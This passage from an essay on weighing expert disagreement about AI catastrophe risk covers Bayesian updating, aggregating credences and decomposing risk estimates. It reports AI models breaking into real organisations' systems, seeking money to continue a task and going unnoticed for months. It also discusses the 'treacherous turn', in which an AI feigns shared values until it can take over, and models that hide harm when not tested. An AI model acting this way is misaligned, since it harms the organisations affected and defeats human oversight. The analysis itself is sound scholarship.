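Bayes' rule shows how far a suspect statement should change a reader's mind. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company would warn of catastrophe if the danger were real, and a 50% chance if it were not, because warnings also make its products sound powerful. A reader who thought the danger 10% likely should then raise that estimate only to about 12% after hearing the warning. Reassurance from a company that would offer it in either case is weak evidence for the same reason. Statements against a speaker's interest are stronger evidence. Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing that its models had broken into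 real organisations' systems, so those reports deserve more weight than its general warnings or its assurances that the risk is low.

Because experts on both sides have interests at stake, this test is more useful for judging statements than for judging people. It also gives a non-specialist a reason to prefer sources whose results could have embarrassed either side, such as a tournament whose organisers publish every score.

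### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can recognise the expertise without sharing it. Success is more impressive if there were many possible answers, because a guess would rarely be right.

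Novices can now check several predictions about AI in this way. They can ask a machine to write a simple program and see that Bringsjord underestimated AI's ability to do this, or ask it to discuss a novel and see that Boden underestimated it there. AI experts also predicted recent AI test scores more accurately than superforecasters did, though a general optimism about technology may explain part of that.

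There is much less evidence for judging predictions about danger. In 2012 Bostrom predicted that agents with ordinary goals would seek resources, and in 2026 a Claude model looked for money to continue its task. That counts slightly in his favour, though he gave no probability or date.

Levy explains why success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. If your new brakes work well, you can infer that your mechanic is good at fitting brakes, but not that you needed new ones. Likewise, someone who correctly predicted that AI would prove famous theorems may not know what goals a more capable system would have. The track-record test therefore counts against Boden and Bringsjord on what machines can do, but is very little help in judging whether Russell or Etzioni is right about catastrophe.

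### Whether novices can use these tests at all

Levy accepts that these are sensible questions to ask about an expert, but objects that answering them takes expertise. A novice who wants to know whether researchers agree too readily must know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. They also need to know how the research works to decide whether funding has corrupted a result. Levy thinks a novice who makes such judgements is at least as unreliable as an expert who makes judgements in someone else's field.

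Levy argues that people use the tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the professors they appoint, but checking those professors' credentials more carefully will not win over someone who thinks the universities are corrupt. Levy proposes improving the signals that institutions give the public, so that reliable sources become easier to recognise.

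The objection has force in the AI dispute. For example, many worried experts know one another through effective altruism. They may have copied the belief from their friends, or they may have studied the evidence, become worried and then sought each other out. A novice cannot tell which is more common without knowing a good deal about these people and their work.

One reply is that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding an answer, because the experts' points of agreement narrow the problem. Levy concedes that this is arguable. For instance, Etzioni and Russell agree that a machine's goals do not come from its intelligence, so a novice can concentrate on whether people will give machines dangerous goals and the freedom to pursue them.

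A reviewer of Levy's article suggested that non-experts can look at who trained whom and who cites whom. Levy answered that these checks expose cranks but not sophisticated imitators of expertise. They would help even less in the AI dispute, since the people on both sides are academics with real publications.

Lackey offers a better reply in an earlier essay, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, which rejects the idea that an expert is an authority whose word should replace a novice's other reasons. That idea is useless when two authorities contradict each other and nobody knows which is better. It works better when one source is known to be the best, because mixing in worse sources lowers accuracy. For example, if a light flashes green 75% of the time, someone who always predicts green will be right 75% of the time, while someone who predicts green at random 75% of the time will be right only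 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Lackey treats experts as advisers, like expert witnesses whose evidence a jury weighs. A novice can judge whether an adviser explains things clearly, responds to questions and takes objections seriously, even without knowing who is right. Levy could fairly object that clear explanations are sometimes false, and Lackey agrees that reliability still matters. But under her model, the novice doesn't have to decide which expert is right. It takes much less expertise to decide whether Russell's view deserves some weight than to decide whether he or Etzioni is correct.

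Levy also remarks that a dispute usually ends when everyone can easily read the track record. The history of AI fits this well. Few people still argue about whether a machine could hold a conversation, but the argument about catastrophe continues because nobody has a track record that would settle it.

### When equally good experts disagree

Experts face a related problem when they disagree with each other. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally likely to be right about a question. In a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think both should become much less confident in their answers until they have checked.

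Lackey sets out the argument for this reaction. If you think a peer is as likely to be right as you are, you have no good reason to prefer your own answer, so it is irrational to cling to it. Applied to AI, the argument implies that Russell and Etzioni should each move a long way towards the other's view, or withhold belief altogether.

Philosophers who would hold firm, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence, not only on who disagrees. If Russell has assessed the arguments correctly and Etzioni has made a mistake, it seems odd for Russell to give up a well-supported belief because Etzioni disagrees. But a person who has made a mistake usually feels just as sure. Holding firm is easier to defend when the other answer is absurd. If the friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, nobody would settle on a figure halfway between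 the two answers.

In the eight-week study of 2023, both sides mostly stuck to their estimates. Their starting medians were 25% and 0.1%, so meeting halfway would have put both at about 12.5%. Each group apparently thought the other was well informed but wrong about which parts of history resemble AI. That was reasonable only if they had grounds for thinking so apart from the disagreement itself.

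A novice has much less reason than an expert to keep their own view when others disagree, because the case for doing so depends on having assessed the evidence well. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public should suspend judgement while specialists in the same field remain divided over the facts. The experts' opposing opinions offset one another, but this does not make a non-expert's opinion any better than theirs.

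Watson distinguishes such cases from disputes in which experts are answering different questions. In 2021 British vaccine advisers declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for children aged 12 to 15 because they were uncertain about its safety. The government authorised it a few days later after also considering mental health and lost schooling. Some of the AI dispute is like this. When Etzioni says that faked media is the urgent problem and Russell says that superintelligence could be catastrophic, both can be right, so a novice does not have to choose between them. Experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and suspending judgement on that does not mean giving it a probability of 50%, or of zero.

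### Combining their credences

Someone who needs a single probability can combine the experts' probability estimates. The easiest method is to average them. Another is to convert each probability into odds, take the geometric mean of the odds (for two numbers, the square root of their product) and convert the result back into a probability.

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The average of these forecasts is (3 + 0.38) / 2, or about 1.7%. Another way to combine them is to convert them to odds, which are 0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 0.0309 and 0.0038 / 0.9962 ≈ 0.0038. The square root of the product of these odds is about 0.0109, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0109 / 1.0109, or about 1.1%.

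The methods differ much more when the views are extreme. The table includes Yampolskiy's 99% together with an invented sceptic at 0.01%.

| Two credences | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 99% and 0.01% | 49.5% | 9% |
| 99% and 0.0001% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 99.99% and 0.01% | 50% | 50% |

If the sceptic's estimate drops from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the average barely changes, because the estimate has fallen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But the sceptic's odds fall a hundredfold, and the geometric mean of the two experts' odds falls tenfold. Similarly, raising an estimate from 99% to 99.99% multiplies the odds by about 100.

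One very high estimate can dominate an average. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 99%, the average is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.3%. But the geometric mean depends heavily on whether an expert says one in ten thousand or one in a million, and the wording of a question can enormously change people's estimates of such tiny risks.

The better method depends on why the experts disagree. If one of two experts is right about how the world works and a novice cannot tell which, the novice should average their probabilities, because a 50% chance that the risk is 99% already makes the overall risk about 50%. If both are making imperfect estimates from much the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds is often more sensible, since it stops one extreme figure from overwhelming the other. Neither method corrects for shared sources. If three experts say 3% and a fourth says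 0.38%, the average is about 2.3%, but if the first three all took their figure from the same book, the average should be closer to 1.7%, because that figure should count only once.

The weights can matter even more than the method. Yampolskiy and an extreme sceptic disagree about whether controlling a superintelligence is possible, so averaging suits their case better. But the average of 49.5% comes from weighting the two equally, as if Yampolskiy had an even chance of being right, and his arguments that control is impossible don't justify that much trust. If Yampolskiy gets a weight of 10% and the sceptic 90%, the average falls to 9.9%.

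## The case for keeping an open mind, and the objections to it

A non-specialist is unlikely to end up with a credence very close to 0 or 1, however they weigh the experts. Keeping an open mind means accepting this, knowing what evidence would change the figure, and acting in proportion to it. It does not require giving both sides equal weight. Someone who sees a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century thinks the sceptics are probably right, but still has an open mind if some discovery could move them to 10% or 0.1%. Sticking to 50% whatever happened would be closed-minded.

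A single probability doesn't show how much a person thinks they know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Lohn suggests dividing a judgement about AI in the same way, into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability of catastrophe is then the evidence for it divided by the sum of the evidence for and against.

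| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

The people in the first two rows both say 25%, but the first claims to know everything relevant and the second claims to know almost nothing, so new findings should move the second much more. The last two rows match the concerned and sceptical groups in the eight-week study of 2023. Lohn points out that these groups could agree fully about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them about this, so it is only a possibility. The three shares are as hard to estimate as a probability, but it is still useful to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is on each side.

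### The argument from unequal stakes

The case for taking the danger seriously does not require anyone to think it likely. It has four premises:

1. Informed people disagree about whether superintelligence will come and whether it would be dangerous.
2. No argument on either side is conclusive.
3. Wrongly dismissing the danger would be much worse than wrongly preparing for it.
4. Preparation takes a long time.

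If all four are true, some preparation should start before anyone has settled the dispute.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the third premise in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors treat many patients for heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

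Even a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at only 0.1% is accepting an expected loss of eight million lives, since about eight billion people are alive. A research programme that removed one-hundredth of that risk would save 80,000 lives on average. But the one-hundredth is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Chalmers thinks a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion this century would justify at least a hundred people thinking hard about it. He accepts that their work might not improve the outcome, but replies that nobody can judge this without doing a good deal of the thinking first.

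Dafoe and Russell support the fourth premise by comparing the risk to climate change, which people work on even though its worst effects are decades away, and to nuclear meltdowns. It would be foolish to put off studying meltdowns until a reactor overheats. These comparisons support starting early, but they don't show how large the danger is. Climate scientists can measure warming and engineers know how a reactor works, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence.

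### Multiplying the steps

One way to arrive at a credence is to split the prediction into steps. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, uses three: people build human-level AI within 100 years (A), those machines rapidly make themselves far more intelligent than people (B), and this changes the world beyond recognition (C). In his account C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so

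p(C) = p(A) × p(B | A) × p(C | B)

where p(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen then asks what range of values a reasonable person could give each step.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, if A happens | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, if B happens | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

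He rules out more extreme values because they would require a deep understanding of minds and machines that nobody has. People are also too sure of themselves in general. In a 1960 experiment he cites, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

Suppose a reader chooses 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives a 10% chance of a transformed world. That transformation might be for the better. If the reader thinks one in ten would be catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 1%.

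The formula is correct, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. The second and third probabilities must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and people often forget how much that should change their estimates. For example, suppose there is an even chance that intelligence is easy to engineer, in which case each step has a probability of 0.9, or hard, in which case each has a probability of 0.1. Considered alone, each step has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the true probability of all three is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or about 36%. Building human-level AI would be strong evidence that intelligence is easy to engineer, which would make the later steps much more likely.

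Leaving out other routes also makes the answer too low. In the reader's example, there is a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance that human-level AI arrives but does not rapidly improve itself. Companies could still run millions of copies of it, or human engineers could reach superintelligence slowly. If there is a 30% chance that this transforms the world anyway, that adds 9 percentage points, raising the total from 10% to 19%.

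Nielsen's lower limits can make the final probability too high. If nobody may assign less than 0.1 to a step they don't understand, any story with three such steps gets a probability of at least 0.001, however silly it is. The limit makes sense only where there is some positive evidence for a step, as there is for human-level AI, because otherwise the 0.1 reflects only the reader's ignorance.

### Which disagreements matter most

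*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) applies the same method to a dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. In its model, six things must all go wrong for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about three of them.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would contain a dangerous AI in time. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to share human values until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks a machine less intelligent than people would find this deception too difficult to keep up, so it would give itself away early. They also disagree about how hard it is to give a machine safe goals. Bostrom expects a machine to protect whatever goals it starts with, while Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on values such as joy,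 growth and choice.

Baum and colleagues chose the numbers for these positions themselves. For each row, the last column shows how much the overall risk rises if only that row's figure changes from Goertzel's to Bostrom's.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom | Goertzel | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 times |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 times |
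| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 times |
| All three | 51% | 10% | 5.1 times |

On these figures, the most important disagreement is over how hard it is to give a machine safe goals. The treacherous turn, which gets far more attention, matters least because Baum and colleagues assumed that it would affect containment only slightly. Weighting each position by how plausible they found it, they put the overall risk at about 25%.

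That 25% is almost certainly too high, as they say, because they set the other three probabilities to 1. They thought one of these, the probability that somebody builds an AI that goes on to improve itself, was well below 1. If it were 0.1, the risk would fall from 25% to 2.5%. That tenfold change is twice as large as the combined effect of all Bostrom and Goertzel's disagreements in the model. To get a better estimate, it is therefore worth spending at least as much time on whether anyone will build such a machine as on what goals it would have.

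Some evidence since 2017 fits Goertzel's prediction better than Bostrom's, because the Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents did not try to hide what they did. But one incident went unnoticed for months, and a machine that doesn't hide its actions is safe only if someone is monitoring it.

### Other problems and present harms

McDermott objected that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war matter more. Dennett objected that people are already handing control to machines that cannot think. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he wrote that each step makes sense at the time, as when a driver trusts satellite navigation or a doctor trusts a diagnostic program, but the result could be "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He also thought that an internet crash could destroy society within days because people depend on the internet so heavily.

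Chalmers replies that the world has enough people to study several problems at once. He is right, but that does not settle which problem the next researcher should study. A better reply to Dennett is that the two dangers overlap. A Claude model that attacked real companies because it mistook them for a simulation had more freedom than its competence justified. Limits on what AI systems can do without permission would help against such failures and against a superintelligence.

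Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more careful case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The four AI researchers accept that extinction by a rogue AI is possible and want some research on it to continue. They object to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, because governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time. They point out that society spends little on defence against asteroids because a strike is very unlikely.

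The comparison with asteroids weakens Richards and colleagues' argument, because even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI about 95 times as likely as asteroids and other natural causes to make humanity extinct by 2100. Their argument is stronger if the aim is to prevent suffering in general, because a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction.

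Many critics say talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and faked media. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered people's rating of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

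This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but the critics are mainly worried about governments and funders. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at what politicians did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the critics would predict. One governor's decisions are weak evidence, and one co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues also concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

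Boden thought the singularity illusory, but she said that worrying about it had done some good by alerting AI researchers to nearer dangers, including unemployment, computer companions and military robots, which were at last being taken seriously. This concession carries more weight coming from a skeptic. The effect may not extend to the public, though. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, anyone who wants public support for regulating AI would do better to talk about those subjects. But if extinction warnings have so little effect on people, they are also unlikely to distract them much from nearer dangers.

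### Tiny probabilities and the burden of proof

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs every earthly concern. Richards and colleagues think the argument from unequal stakes makes the same mistake. If the loss counts as infinite, any probability above zero justifies any measure to prevent it, and ordinary problems never get attention.

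Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is true of most published estimates, but it would not satisfy someone whose own estimate is one in a billion. For that person, it helps to count only the eight billion people now alive. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then amounts to eight expected deaths, and almost any other problem deserves the money more. A 0.1% chance amounts to eight million. The argument goes wrong only when someone adds trillions of possible future people, which can make even tiny probabilities seem decisive. A careful supporter can leave future people out, since the argument works for moderate probabilities without them.

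Richards and colleagues also argue that AI researchers cannot really believe in the danger, because most would refuse to stop AI research or let governments control it like nuclear weapons. This no longer fits the evidence well, since more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The argument was never strong anyway, because a person can take a 1% risk seriously and think that it justifies safety research but not a ban.

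Another objection, from Bringsjord and Thorstad, is that the burden of proof lies with believers. Price argues that it lies with anyone who wants to set the danger aside, and that they need an exceptionally good case because a mistaken dismissal could be so disastrous.

Both sides can be right, because whether an intelligence explosion is likely and whether to prepare for one are different questions. Thorstad's arguments are a reason to think it unlikely, but someone who agrees may still have reason to prepare, just as a doctor can order a heart scan without believing that the patient is having a heart attack.

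Price does set the acceptable risk too low. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Nobody could show that any powerful new technology was that safe before building it. The figure is harmless as a standard for studying a danger, but making it a condition for building anything would amount to a ban, which needs its own justification.

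### The cost of precaution

Precautions can also do harm. Mandel points out that a civilisation which avoids every risky technology may never develop the one it needs to survive some other threat. The superforecasters' 2022 figures allow a rough estimate of this harm. Subtracting their 0.38% for extinction by AI from their 1% for extinction by any cause leaves about 0.6% by 2100, or 0.08 percentage points per decade. If a superintelligence would remove all those other risks, delaying it by ten years would have to cut the risk from AI by about a fifth (0.08 / 0.38) to avoid raising the total risk of extinction. A delay would also postpone any cures that AI might find, which could cause many more deaths than the added risk of extinction.

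Some precautions may increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Bostrom once suggested that the scientists on a superintelligence project should work in physical isolation, while Goertzel thinks an AI is more likely to learn human values if it deals with many people. In Baum and colleagues' model, suppose strict confinement lowers the chance that containment fails from 0.6 to 0.4 but raises the chance that the machine has unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.8. The product of the two then rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. In a political example from Richards and colleagues, restrictions on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system out of careless hands, but they could also make the industry less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

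These drawbacks are a strong objection to long bans but a weak one to safety research, outside testing and emergency plans, which are inexpensive and useful in most futures. Asterisk's editorial *Why Worry?* (2023) takes roughly this view. The editors admit that slowing AI would have drawbacks and that no particular story of certain doom has convinced them, but they are still afraid.

### What should change a reader's mind

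Richards and colleagues describe "checkpoints" that AI would have to pass before it could threaten humanity, such as a fully automated economy or control of weapons of mass destruction. The last row of the table is based on these checkpoints, and the other rows are based on the disputes between the experts.

| Question | Would raise concern | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Can machines do the whole range of human work? | Public models meet an employer's standard on tasks that nobody has set out for them | Models still fall short after several more years of heavy spending |
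| Would they go far beyond us? | Research becomes several times faster without a matching rise in computing power | Each generation improves less than the last, despite more research |
| Would they act against people's interests? | Models that did well in tests cause harm in use and conceal it | More capable models keep respecting limits under pressure, even when they see no sign of a test |
| Could people stop them? | AI runs power stations, chip factories or weapons without human staff | Outside evaluators can reliably predict misconduct from a model's inner workings |

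Some of these signs would come too late to be much use. Swoboda and colleagues argue that once a superintelligence exists, it could get around the remaining checkpoints by manipulating people or earning its own money. A fully automated economy is therefore a poor sign to wait for, and signs that could appear while people are still clearly in control deserve more attention.

It also helps to decide in advance how much each observation should count. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. They think the chance of seeing models conceal serious harm by 2030 is 60% if the catastrophe is coming and 20% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, seeing such concealment by then should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to about 14%, and not seeing it should lower their estimate to about 2.6%.
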